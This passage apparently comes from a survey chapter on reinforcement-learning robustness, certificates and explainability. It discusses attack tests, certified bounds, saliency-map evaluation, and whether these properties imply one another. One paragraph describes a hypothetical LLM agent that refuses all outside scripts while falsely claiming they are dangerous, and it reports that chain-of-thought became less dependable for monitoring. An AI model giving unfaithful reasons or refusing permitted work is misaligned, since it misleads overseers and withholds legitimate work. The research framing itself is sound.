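WocaR-RL is meant to steer a policy towards actions with a good worst case, but the version that Andam and colleagues trained without an added smoothness penalty lost almost all its reward. Radial lost under 1% of its reward on HalfCheetah, but the smoothness method with automatic λ earned more even under attack. In the last row, the policy earned 3,108 under SA-RL but only 1,603 under PA-AD, so testing with SA-RL alone would have made it look more robust than it was.

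These results probably make all the methods look somewhat better than they are. Andam and colleagues trained many agents with each method, screened them, and reported the one that did best under the full set of attacks. Results also varied widely between episodes, especially on Walker2d.

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence in *RoAd-RL* and found that it is difficult to choose the strongest attack in advance. Their score is averaged over a range of attack strengths, and a score of 1 means the attack has no effect on average. On a simulated moon landing, the fast gradient sign method reduced one agent's score to 0.793, while a ten-step version reduced it only to 0.848. For another agent, the ten-step version did much more damage, reducing the score to 0.590, compared with 0.967 for the fast gradient sign method.

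Some of the defences did more harm than the attacks. A detector that replaced suspicious observations lowered the first agent's score under the one-step attack from 0.793 to −2.0. Averaging the last three observations helped more, raising the second agent's score under the ten-step attack from 0.590 to 0.752. A third agent scored 1.43 under attack, but Mohan and colleagues don't count this as robustness, because the agent was so poor that the disturbance happened to improve its score.

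A defence may also look strong because the testers used attacks that it can stop. *ARB4WM* notes that apparent robustness can depend heavily on the tests used. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, earlier attacks limited to an ε-ball can't get past defences that use a diffusion model, though other attacks might.

### Certificates

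A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a proof about all of them. For reward, the two approaches give limits on opposite sides of the true worst case:

certified reward ≤ worst-case reward ≤ reward under the strongest attack tried.

In the corridor problem with ε = 0.1, the worst-case reward is 7.2. A tester who tries only random errors will measure about 7.6, which is too optimistic. A simple certificate might be based on two facts: errors can change the robot's action on at most 20% of deliveries, and each change loses at most 4. The robot must then earn at least 7.6 − 0.8 = 6.8. This bound is correct but too pessimistic, because half of those changes would send the robot down the short corridor and raise its reward.

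If the gap between the two limits is small, the designer knows the worst case fairly precisely, but if it is large, they can't tell whether the policy is fragile or the proof is loose. For cost, the certified limit is instead the upper one, and the designer needs it to be within the budget.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend certificates to designers who care about bad outcomes as well as the average. Their score for a policy with total reward X is

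(1/β) log E[exp(βX)], which is roughly the mean of X plus β/2 times its variance.

A negative β penalises variation. With β = −0.2, a policy that always earns 5 scores 5, while one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability scores about 2.8.

To certify this score, Li and colleagues add random noise to every observation before the policy acts on it. An attacker then shifts only the centre of the distribution of noisy observations, so the distributions with and without the attack overlap. If the attacker can change the observation's numbers by at most ε in total, the two distributions differ by at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Li and colleagues then run the policy many times without an attack and calculate the lowest score consistent with a difference of that size. This bound allows for sampling error and holds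 with 99% confidence.

The guarantee applies only to the policy with added noise, and its derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. The budget ε covers the whole episode, whereas Andam and colleagues allow a change of up to ε at every step. Changing one number by 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps would use a total budget of 50, but the certificates for the moon-landing task cover only budgets below 1. Those certificates also become loose quickly as ε grows. The noise in that task has a standard deviation of 0.05, so at ε = 0.2 the distributions of noisy observations with and without the attack can differ by 95%, and the proof cannot rule out results close to the worst that the policy ever produces.

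Li and colleagues then varied β during training and compared the certified bounds. Risk-averse training generally gave higher bounds than ordinary training, especially for large attacks. On the moon-landing task, the bound rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The bound rose and fell in a similar way in a pole-balancing task and in a problem about when to repair a machine. Each curve shows only one policy per value of β, so the exact turning point may be partly due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the same pattern in three tasks.

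The machine problem suggests a reason. The best policy is to repair the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. Li and colleagues argue that misreading the wear is then less likely to change the decision. Mistakes near a low threshold probably also do less harm, because the machine is still far from breaking down. But if the threshold is too low, the policy wastes money on early repairs. The loose bounds for large attacks may also favour risk-averse policies, since these bounds depend mostly on a policy's worst results, which risk-averse training tries to improve.

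### Robust to some changes and fragile to others

A certificate covers only the changes in its perturbation set. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested Atari policies with a different kind of change: adjusting brightness and contrast, blurring, rotating or shifting the screen, altering the perspective, and adding compression artefacts. None of these requires knowledge of the policy. Korkmaz measured their impact as the share of the possible score that the policy lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), averaged over ten runs.

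Policies trained in the ordinary way did badly. In the game BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997, compared with 0.982 for an attack optimised against the policy. In Pong, a slight change of perspective had an impact of 0.996, although it altered the picture by only 0.014 on a scale designed to match human perception, compared with 0.613 for the optimised attack.

Korkmaz then compared ordinary training with SA-DDQN and RADIAL, two methods that train a policy to resist small changes to each pixel. These are some of the impacts in BankHeist:

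| Change | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| Rotation | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 |
| Shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.989 |

At these settings, almost every policy collapsed, though SA-DDQN resisted blur far better than the others. The evidence that robust training made policies more fragile comes from a second experiment, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of four of the changes. Brightness increases between 3.1 and 20 had an impact close to 1 on the adversarially trained policies and a negligible impact on the ordinary policy. Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training gives more robust policies. The results support this for mild changes of some kinds, but the blur result is evidence against it.

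One possible explanation is that optimised attacks consist mostly of fine patterns, whereas a change in brightness affects the whole screen evenly. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, calculated the smallest changes that fool each kind of policy, and found that those for adversarially trained policies were made up more of broad, gradual patterns. Training against fine patterns may therefore have moved the weakness elsewhere. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fits this explanation, since it found that adversarially trained policies still relied on fragile features, but in different parts of the screen.

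Even changes of the familiar kind can harm adversarially trained policies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), a change calculated for an ordinary policy in one game cut the performance of adversarially trained policies in two other games by 54.6% and 65.9%. Korkmaz wrote all of these studies, so the finding still needs independent replication.

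None of this contradicts a certificate, because a brightness change larger than ε lies outside the ε-ball that the certificate covers, however natural it looks to a person.

### Choosing the perturbation set

The ε-ball is convenient for proofs but matches few real faults. It lets every number in an observation vary independently, so it includes combinations that no sensor would produce, yet it excludes the change caused by a camera slipping by one pixel. Its size is often set by convention. Andam and colleagues used 0.15 for HalfCheetah and 0.05 for Walker2d because earlier studies did. This makes results comparable but doesn't link them to the errors of any real sensor.

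Requiring robustness to a larger set of disturbances can also lower reward. To stay within budget under every sensor error up to ε, the delivery robot has to lower its threshold to 0.4 − ε, which reduces its undisturbed reward to 7.6 − 4ε. At ε = 0.4, the sensor is useless because the robot can never take the short corridor.

The hospital could choose ε by comparing the sensor's readings with actual crowding for a few months. That would capture ordinary errors, but probably not rare faults such as a sensor stuck at zero, which would send the robot down the short corridor every time and cause 0.5 bumps per delivery. The hospital would have to judge how much reward to give up for protection against faults that nobody has recorded, because neither attack tests nor certificates can determine that.

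## Explainability: what is explained, to whom, and how an explanation is tested

People at a hospital want different things from an explanation of its delivery robot. The engineer who repairs it may want to know which sensor reading sent it down the wrong corridor, while a nurse who uses the same corridors wants to know when to expect it.

### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable policy is one that a person can read directly, while a post-hoc explanation is an account that a separate method produces after training. A local explanation accounts for one action in one situation, and a global explanation describes how the agent behaves overall.

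*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a policy, a stretch of behaviour or a single action. Among the papers on policies, 54 learn a readable policy directly and 34 train a readable copy of an opaque one. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead sorts methods by what the explanation identifies: parts of the observation, moments in an episode, training examples, or the structure of the policy itself. Saulières notes that the field has no agreed classification.

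Half of the readable copies in Saulières's count are decision trees, which lead to an action through a series of simple questions. Suppose the delivery robot also knows whether it is visiting hours, which cover a quarter of its deliveries. Visitors tend to stop without warning, so bumps are twice as likely at the same level of crowding. With a penalty of 10 per bump, the best policy fits into a small tree:

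- Is it visiting hours?
  - Yes: take the short corridor if crowding is below 0.2, otherwise the long one.
  - No: take the short corridor if crowding is below 0.4, otherwise the long one.

This policy causes 0.07 bumps per delivery, within the budget of 0.08. If the tree controls the robot, it is an interpretable policy. If the tree only imitates a network that controls the robot, it is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong.

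A popular method for training such copies is VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, describes its steps:

1. Run the latest tree (or the network, in the first round) and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to the earlier ones and draw a sample, giving more weight to states where a bad action would lose more reward.
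4. Train a new tree on the sample.
5. Repeat, and keep the best tree from all the rounds.

The weights make a large difference for the delivery robot. When crowding is 0.39, choosing the wrong corridor loses 0.1 outside visiting hours but 3.8 during them, including the penalty for bumps, so the visiting-hours example gets 38 times the weight.

A saliency map explains a single decision by showing which parts of an observation affect it most. One common method blurs each part in turn and measures how much the action probabilities change. Suppose a robot has a 30% chance of entering a corridor. Blurring a nurse in the camera image raises the chance to 90%, blurring a parked trolley raises it to 45%, and blurring a notice board has no effect. The map shows the nurse brightly, the trolley dimly and the notice board not at all.

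This method can miss causes whose effects depend on each other. If two nurses stand in the corridor and either is enough to keep the robot out, blurring one at a time doesn't change the robot's decision, so the map highlights neither. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of methods that change one region at a time.

Another kind of local explanation splits the agent's estimate of future reward into components. The agent learns a separate estimate for each type of reward and chooses the action with the highest sum. With crowding at 0.3, the delivery robot's estimates would be:

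| Choice | Delivery | Bumps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, outside visiting hours | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| Short corridor, during visiting hours | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Long corridor, at any time | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A nurse can see from this table that the robot changes its route during visiting hours because it expects more bumps, and that the short corridor is still quicker.

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) gives a global explanation of a policy by turning it into a graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. The method first groups states by the agent's action, then keeps splitting the groups on whichever feature most affects expected future reward.

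In one of their examples, an agent has to make item 1, which uses up items 3 and 4. Making item 3 also uses up an item 4, and the agent can hold only one of each. It may start with any combination of items 2, 3 and 4, so there are eight possible states before it reaches the goal. The best policy needs only four nodes:

| What the agent holds | What it makes | What it holds next |
|---|---|---|
| Neither 3 nor 4 | Item 4 | 4 but not 3 |
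| 4 but not 3 | Item 3 | 3 but not 4 |
| 3 but not 4 | Item 4 | Both 3 and 4 |
| Both 3 and 4 | Item 1 | The goal |

Item 2 appears nowhere in the graph, so a reader can see that the agent ignores it. Topin and Veloso tested problems with up to about a billion states and found that the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. When chance affected which ingredients the agent lost, the graph predicted the agent's actions less accurately for steps further ahead.

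A short video can also summarise an agent's behaviour. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) selects clips of the moments when the choice of action matters most. For the delivery robot, those are mainly moments when the corridor is packed. The clips would show that the robot avoids crowds, but probably not how crowded a corridor has to be before it turns away.

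### Measures that disagree

The fidelity of a readable copy of a policy is usually defined as the share of states in which the copy and the agent choose the same action. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses this definition. Size is even easier to measure, by counting a tree's questions or a graph's nodes.

A short tree can have low fidelity in the cases that matter. Suppose the hospital simplifies the robot's tree to one rule: take the short corridor when crowding is below 0.4. The rule and the network differ only when crowding is between 0.2 and 0.4 during visiting hours, so they agree on 95% of deliveries. But during visiting hours, a nurse who relies on the rule will wrongly predict the robot's route on one delivery in five. If the hospital let the simplified tree control the robot, the robot would cause 0.10 bumps per delivery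 and exceed the budget.

Large trees have the opposite problem. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always work out the rule behind a VIPER tree's action, but people can't do the calculation themselves when the tree is deep. The difficulty depends partly on whether one wants to understand a single decision or the whole policy. Following one decision through a tree ten levels deep takes ten comparisons, but understanding the whole policy could mean learning 1,024 rules.

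Saliency maps don't choose actions, so researchers test their fidelity by removing parts of the observation. If the agent does much worse without the parts that a map marks as important, the map scores well. Zuo and colleagues used several such tests to compare their own method, VisionMask, with five others. These are some of their results for an agent playing *Super Mario Bros.*:

| Method | Same action from the highlighted parts alone | Instability (lower is better) | Concentration on few pixels |
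|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 78.7% | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| RISE | 80.5% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| SARFA | 16.9% | 68.7 | 65.5 |
| VisionMask | 95.9% | 38.0 | 82.3 |

Instability measures how much the map changes when the picture changes slightly. RISE has the most stable maps, but they cover almost the whole screen, so they tell a reader little. LIME highlights the fewest pixels but has the least stable maps. VisionMask does best in the first column, as expected, because its training rewards almost exactly what that column measures. A map that highlighted everything would also score 100% in that column.

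None of these measures involves a person reading the explanation. Studies that do involve one usually ask people to predict the agent's next action. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people may guess correctly without understanding anything, and that one action reveals little about an agent that takes thousands. They suggest also asking what goal the agent is pursuing, or what would have to change for it to act differently.

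It also matters whose action people predict. In the SILVER study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning had to predict what the decision tree would choose, not what the agent it imitated would choose. If people predicted a tree correctly 90% of the time and the tree matched the agent 90% of the time, they might be right about the agent only 80% of the time.

Prediction tests have had mixed results. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations written by a language model at least quadrupled the odds of correctly predicting the next action, compared with no explanation or either of two simpler kinds. Their effect did not differ significantly from that of explanations written by human experts. But *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that saliency maps helped no more than plain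 screenshots in predicting what a Pacman agent would do.

People given explanations of an agent can score better on one measure of understanding and worse on another in the same study. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 people who were not AI experts. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game and saw saliency maps, a breakdown of the agent's value estimate into six reward types, both, or neither. Those who saw both described the agent's method significantly better than those who saw neither. Yet at three of the 14 decisions, those who saw both were the least accurate at predicting the agent's action, and those who saw neither were the most accurate. Some participants tried to account for everything they had seen, while people with no explanation used simple rules, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", that happened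 to be right.

The split value estimate did help with a different task, finding a fault in the agent. The estimate included a penalty for harming the agent's own side even when the agent was attacking an enemy, apparently because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the estimate split by reward type. A test of next-action prediction could easily have missed this benefit, because the trained agent never attacked a friend when it had another option.

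### Testing what saliency maps seem to show

In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Trained agents sometimes open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and a saliency map may highlight the area around the gap. The map alone does not show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, investigated how researchers reach such conclusions. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Every claim treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three had further experimental evidence. Some claims seemed impossible to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

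Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own. Saliency methods usually alter pixels, which can produce images that never occur in the game. They instead used software that let them set the score and the positions of objects in the game. If a bright area reflected something the agent had learned about an object, it should follow that object when the object moved. They checked this with three kinds of saliency map.

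The test for the tunnel in Breakout was to shift the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less bright when it was moved left and brighter when it was moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended on the tunnel's position, not just its presence.

The other two tests used Amidar, a game in which the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to choose its route. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the score every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it at one value, and making it count down from 3,000. These changes affected the agent's reward by different amounts, and the agent did worse when the score changed erratically. But the brightness of the score stayed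 close to its original pattern in all four cases. The agent did depend on the display in some way, but the map gave almost no indication of which changes would harm its performance.

Measurements over 1,000 frames didn't support another impression, that enemies were brighter when they were near the player, as one would expect if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. When Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and brightness was practically zero, ranging from −0.063 to 0.039 across the five enemies.

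Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest explanations but can't establish them. This seems right, although their results do not show that the maps were wrong about the pixels. A policy can be sensitive to a tunnel in one frame without generally aiming at tunnels. In the tunnel and enemy tests, they measured only the brightness of the saliency maps, not where the agent sent the ball or how well it escaped. Those results remove the evidence for the explanations but do not prove them false. The tests covered two games and one training algorithm.

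### Later tests of saliency maps and other explanations

Researchers now have more ways to score a saliency map, including the tests that Zuo and colleagues used, but many still use maps mainly for exploration. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only two earlier studies that analysed saliency maps systematically and quantitatively to learn something general about agents. One reported that agents' attention in Atari games became more like human gaze during training, and that this was associated with better performance.

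Opinion surveys also remain common. Zuo and colleagues showed saliency maps to 63 people and asked whether the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions. Over 89% said yes, but the researchers did not test whether the participants had understood the agent.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. To test the explanations, they showed 100 people four kinds and asked which goal the agent had. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

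| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but they were right far less often. Those who felt very confident after reading the sentence were correct only 20.8% of the time. The reward forecast did well mainly because one goal was easy to spot. Only the agent whose goal was to lose a life forecast negative rewards.

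The test put the saliency map and the sentence at a disadvantage because they describe only the next action, not a goal. Towers and colleagues report that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and each person answered only four questions about each kind of explanation. Even so, a developer who asked people only to rate their own understanding would have wrongly ranked the sentence above the reward forecast.

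### Written reasoning as an explanation

An agent built on a language model often writes out its reasoning before it runs a program or gives an answer. People can read this text as an explanation of the agent's action, but it may not describe what led the agent to act.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it is consistent with the process behind the decision. It treats prediction as a special case, in which a person or another language model has to anticipate the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this prediction test. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts the model's output for a changed input.

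Suppose an agent refuses to run a clean-up script and writes that the script would delete patient records. A tester replaces it with a script from the same sender that deletes only temporary files. A reader who believes the explanation will predict that the agent runs the new script. If the agent refuses again, its stated reason was at best incomplete, and it may be refusing everything from that sender. Forward simulation might not reveal this, because reasoning that ends with "so I should refuse" already states the action the reader is supposed to predict.

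Testers can measure how much an explanation adds by comparing readers' predictions with and without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* does this in two phases, with both people and language models as readers. If readers were right 70% of the time before seeing the explanations and 75% afterwards, the explanations would have added only five percentage points.

Testing explanations on people is expensive, so some researchers train a model to use instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model, with the same architecture as the original, to predict the original's outputs from its inputs and explanations. The paper relies on earlier evidence that such prediction scores correlate with people's judgements of how useful an explanation is. The second model might pick up patterns in the explanations that a person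 would overlook, so a high score is weaker evidence that the explanations help people than a test on people would be.

An explanation can help readers predict an agent's behaviour without being faithful. If the agent refuses every script from outside the hospital but always writes that the script looks dangerous, a reader will often predict its refusals correctly if most outside scripts are dangerous. Only a test with a safe outside script would reveal that the explanation is false. Developers also read agents' reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this reasoning had become less dependable for monitoring in GPT-6 Astra.

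### Whose understanding counts

Researchers don't know how to convert explainability results such as 95% fidelity, a decision tree with three questions, and 53% correct guesses about a goal to a common scale. An agent can rank first on one measure and last on another.

The result also depends on the reader. Gyevnar and Towers argue that an explanation that helps a researcher find a fault may not help a user decide when to trust the agent. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends giving users a plain account of the agent's strategy and giving developers details of the network's inner workings. For the delivery robot, the split value estimate might suit the engineer, while the two crowding thresholds might be more useful to a nurse.

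Comparing two agents is also difficult because some policies are easier to predict than others, whatever the explanation. If a robot always took the long corridor, every nurse could predict its next action without an explanation.

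## What it would mean for one property to imply another

A robot that always takes the long corridor has all three properties, but none of them causes the others. All three result from the robot doing the same thing on every delivery. Someone who says that safe agents are robust, or that robust agents are easier to explain, presumably means more than that the properties can occur together. They could mean at least four things, and good evidence for one can be very weak evidence for another.

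### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

| Claim | Meaning | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Every policy with property A has property B, because of how people define the two | A proof, or a single counterexample |
| Co-occurrence | Agents with more of A tend to have more of B | Measurements of both on many separately trained agents |
| Joint production | A particular training method increases both A and B | Agents trained with and without the method, but otherwise alike |
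| Practical help | Having A makes it easier for people to obtain or check B | A comparison of how well or how cheaply people manage B with and without A |

Two properties can be correlated across models even when a training method that improves one worsens the other, so the correlation doesn't show that improving one will improve the other. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 image classifiers on nine qualities and found that the more accurate classifiers tended to withstand adversarial attacks better. But when they compared adversarially trained classifiers with matching ordinary ones, the training raised the share of accuracy that survived an attack from 12% to 52% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 82% to 74%.

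*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) claims that one training method produces both constraint satisfaction and robustness. It studies agents that earn a bonus for choosing actions as randomly as the task allows, in an environment that forbids some states. Few actions are safe near a forbidden state, so the agent has little room for randomness there and learns to keep its distance. The resulting policies were generally more robust to noise in their actions. The finding covers only one method and one kind of disturbance. A policy that satisfies its constraints for some other reason, such as a Lagrangian penalty, may not keep that distance.

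Another example is *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which trains agents to do well under the worst of several plausible reward functions. One version of the method also produces a list of feature weights that a person can inspect. VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, produced three decision trees: one proven robust on a version of Pong, one proven never to lose a toy game, and one proven to keep a pole balanced. Each tree was for a different task, so they don't show that any single policy has all of these properties.

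Some methods improve one property but worsen another. B-cos networks are designed to be more interpretable, but in tests by Hesse and colleagues they kept 26% of their accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 58% for matching standard networks.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of practical help: networks that are easier to read may also be easier to prove things about. For each task, Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random questions about whether a small neural network could ever choose certain actions in certain states, and timed the proofs that it could not. A useful question would be whether a landing craft close to the ground could ever push itself downwards. The proofs took much longer for the networks that scored as harder to read. The questions were random, though,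 and Kohler and colleagues say that writing questions to cover every risk is an open problem.

People can also benefit from being able to read the constraints rather than the policy. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) learns constraints from an expert's behaviour as decision trees, which a developer can refine after training. To measure the benefit, someone would have to give other developers the same job with constraints they couldn't read.

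One property can help establish another without being necessary for it. *CORE-RL* (2026) tests a vendor's policy for safety violations and robustness while treating it as a black box, so a buyer can check both without examining the policy's internals.

### The delivery robot with an unreliable sensor

Entailment is the easiest claim to test, because one counterexample refutes it. The robot's sensor may now misread crowding by up to 0.05 in either direction, and the budget is still 0.08 bumps per delivery. In this example, a policy counts as reward-robust if misreadings never reduce its reward by more than 5%, and as explainable if a nurse can read its rule.

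| Policy | Reward, accurate sensor | Lowest reward, misreadings | Bumps, accurate sensor | Most bumps, misreadings | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short below 0.4 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 0.08 | 0.101 | Yes |
| Always short | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Short below 0.35 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 0.061 | 0.08 | Yes |
| The 0.35 rule inside a large network | 7.4 | 7.2 | 0.061 | 0.08 | No |

The 0.4 rule allows as many bumps as the limit permits, so it has no margin for error. The best permitted policy generally does this when exceeding the limit would increase the reward. If the sensor reads 0.05 too low, the robot takes the short corridor until true crowding reaches 0.45, which raises bumps to 0.101 and the reward from 7.6 to 7.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 leaves just enough margin for the worst misreading. The large network makes the same choice as the 0.35 rule at every reading, but nobody can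 tell that from its weights.

These four policies are enough to break all six entailments:

| If a policy is | Must it also be | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Within budget | Robust | Short below 0.4 goes over budget when the sensor reads low |
| Within budget | Explainable | The 0.35 rule inside a large network |
| Robust | Within budget | Always short earns 10 whatever the sensor reads, but causes 0.5 bumps |
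| Robust | Explainable | The 0.35 rule inside a large network |
| Explainable | Within budget | Always short |
| Explainable | Robust | Short below 0.4 |

This table arguably uses "robust" in two senses. The 0.4 rule is reward-robust, since misreadings reduce its reward by less than 3%, but it isn't constraint-robust. "Always short" is also reward-robust but not constraint-robust.

A more contrived policy answers the complaint about the 0.4 rule. It divides the readings into bands 0.05 wide and sends the robot down the short corridor in every other band, starting from zero and stopping at 0.45. This striped rule earns 7.0 and causes 0.056 bumps, which is well within budget, and a nurse could read it with some patience. But a misreading of 0.05 can move any reading into the next band. The worst pattern of misreadings sends the robot the long way every time and cuts its reward to 6, a loss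 of 14%. So a readable policy within budget need not be reward-robust either. The complaint about "always short" is more serious, because a constraint-robust policy that breaks its budget is much harder to find.

Readability doesn't entail robustness here, but it helps an engineer achieve it. Someone who reads "short below 0.4" and knows the sensor's error can work out 0.101 on paper and change one number. An engineer with only the network version of the 0.4 rule would have to set the sensor to read low and count bumps. They would need about 1,100 deliveries to tell 0.101 from 0.08 with 80% power, even with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

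### Behaviour and representation

The failures that involve explainability follow from an argument that has little to do with corridors:

1. Once the environment, the cost function and the perturbation set are fixed, a policy's actions settle whether it is within budget and whether it is robust.
2. Its actions don't settle whether it is explainable. That also depends on the form in which someone has written the policy, and on who reads it.
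3. Anyone can rewrite a policy in a form that no person can follow without changing a single action.
4. Therefore neither constraint satisfaction nor robustness entails explainability.
5. Some policies that people can read break their budget, and some are fragile.
6. Therefore explainability entails neither constraint satisfaction nor robustness.

Step 3 holds in any environment, because a programmer can always make a rule hard to read by adding pointless arithmetic. Step 5 depends on the task. In an empty building, every policy stays within budget, so a readable one does too, but not because it is readable.

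The experiments by Kohler and colleagues illustrate step 2. They trained small programs, such as decision trees, linear formulas and small networks, to imitate expert networks, then scored each program's readability without asking any people. One score was the time a computer took to compute an action, and the other was the program's size in bytes. At first, programs of the same type got almost the same scores, even when one had many more parameters than another. The scores differed more after Kohler and colleagues rewrote each program as a plain sequence of calculations, which did not change its actions.

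Trees also scored better than networks on time, but a network could score better on size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. This difference between the two scores is similar to the difference between following one decision and learning a whole policy.

A post-hoc explanation can work from behaviour alone, which is a fair objection to step 2. An engineer could feed the large network a hundred readings between 0 and 1, notice that its choice changes at 0.35, and write down the rule. So "explains nothing" is too harsh a verdict on a network that somebody is willing to study. But this method works well here because the robot observes only one number. HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, observes 17, and trying ten values of each would take 10¹⁷ queries. An engineer who tries fewer gets a copy that may be wrong somewhere. In either case the explanation comes from the engineer's work,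 and the policy's good behaviour does not guarantee that this work will be done or will succeed.

More worryingly, classifiers that behave the same can have very different saliency maps. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that, for a wide class of image and data classifiers, one can build a second classifier that gives the same outputs on all realistic data but produces almost any saliency map its builder chooses. The proof assumes that realistic data vary in far fewer directions than there are inputs, as photographs do compared with random pixels.

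Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. The extra term is zero for every real applicant, so the bank makes the same decisions. But the weights are now 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on tax, so an explanation based on them makes gender look irrelevant.

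The same trick should work on a network that scores actions instead of loan applicants, but it supports only part of the argument, because the two classifiers agree only on data that obey the tax rule. If a clerk mistypes the tax figure by 0.01, the manipulated score moves by 10, far more than gender could move it. A bank that also had to keep its decisions steady under small errors couldn't use a manipulation this strong. So Anders and colleagues show that good behaviour under nominal conditions is compatible with almost any explanation, but requiring robustness might rule some of them out.

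### Robustness that includes the undisturbed case

One of the six entailments does hold if "robust" means constraint-robust. The highest cost over a perturbation set can't be lower than the cost in any one case in the set. If "no disturbance" is one of the cases, then

V_c(π) ≤ max V_c(π_h) ≤ κ,

and the policy is within budget under nominal conditions too. This covers most of the sets that researchers use, since an ε-ball around the true observation contains the true observation.

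Under some definitions, robustness implies safety. *Viability of Future Actions* calls a policy robust if it stays out of the failure states despite noise or an adversary, which makes robustness a stronger kind of safety. Shao defines the two separately, with safety as avoiding actions that have catastrophic results and robustness as performing reliably under uncertainty or attack. Under Shao's definitions, a policy could be robust but unsafe if it reliably earned a high reward by doing something catastrophic, as "always short" does on a small scale.

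A robot that stays within budget under every misreading also stays within budget in the nominal case. This implication is of little use to a deployer, because the first property is harder to show than the second. The converse does not hold, as the 0.4 rule shows.

The implication also fails when the set of errors leaves out the case of no error, which can happen for sensible reasons. A hospital might find that its sensor always reads between 0.02 and 0.05 too high, and raise the threshold to 0.42 to compensate. The robot then takes the short corridor only when true crowding is below a level between 0.37 and 0.40, depending on the error, so it stays within budget for every error in the set. When a technician repairs the sensor, the robot's cost rises to 0.088, which is over budget.

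### Whether robust behaviour is simpler

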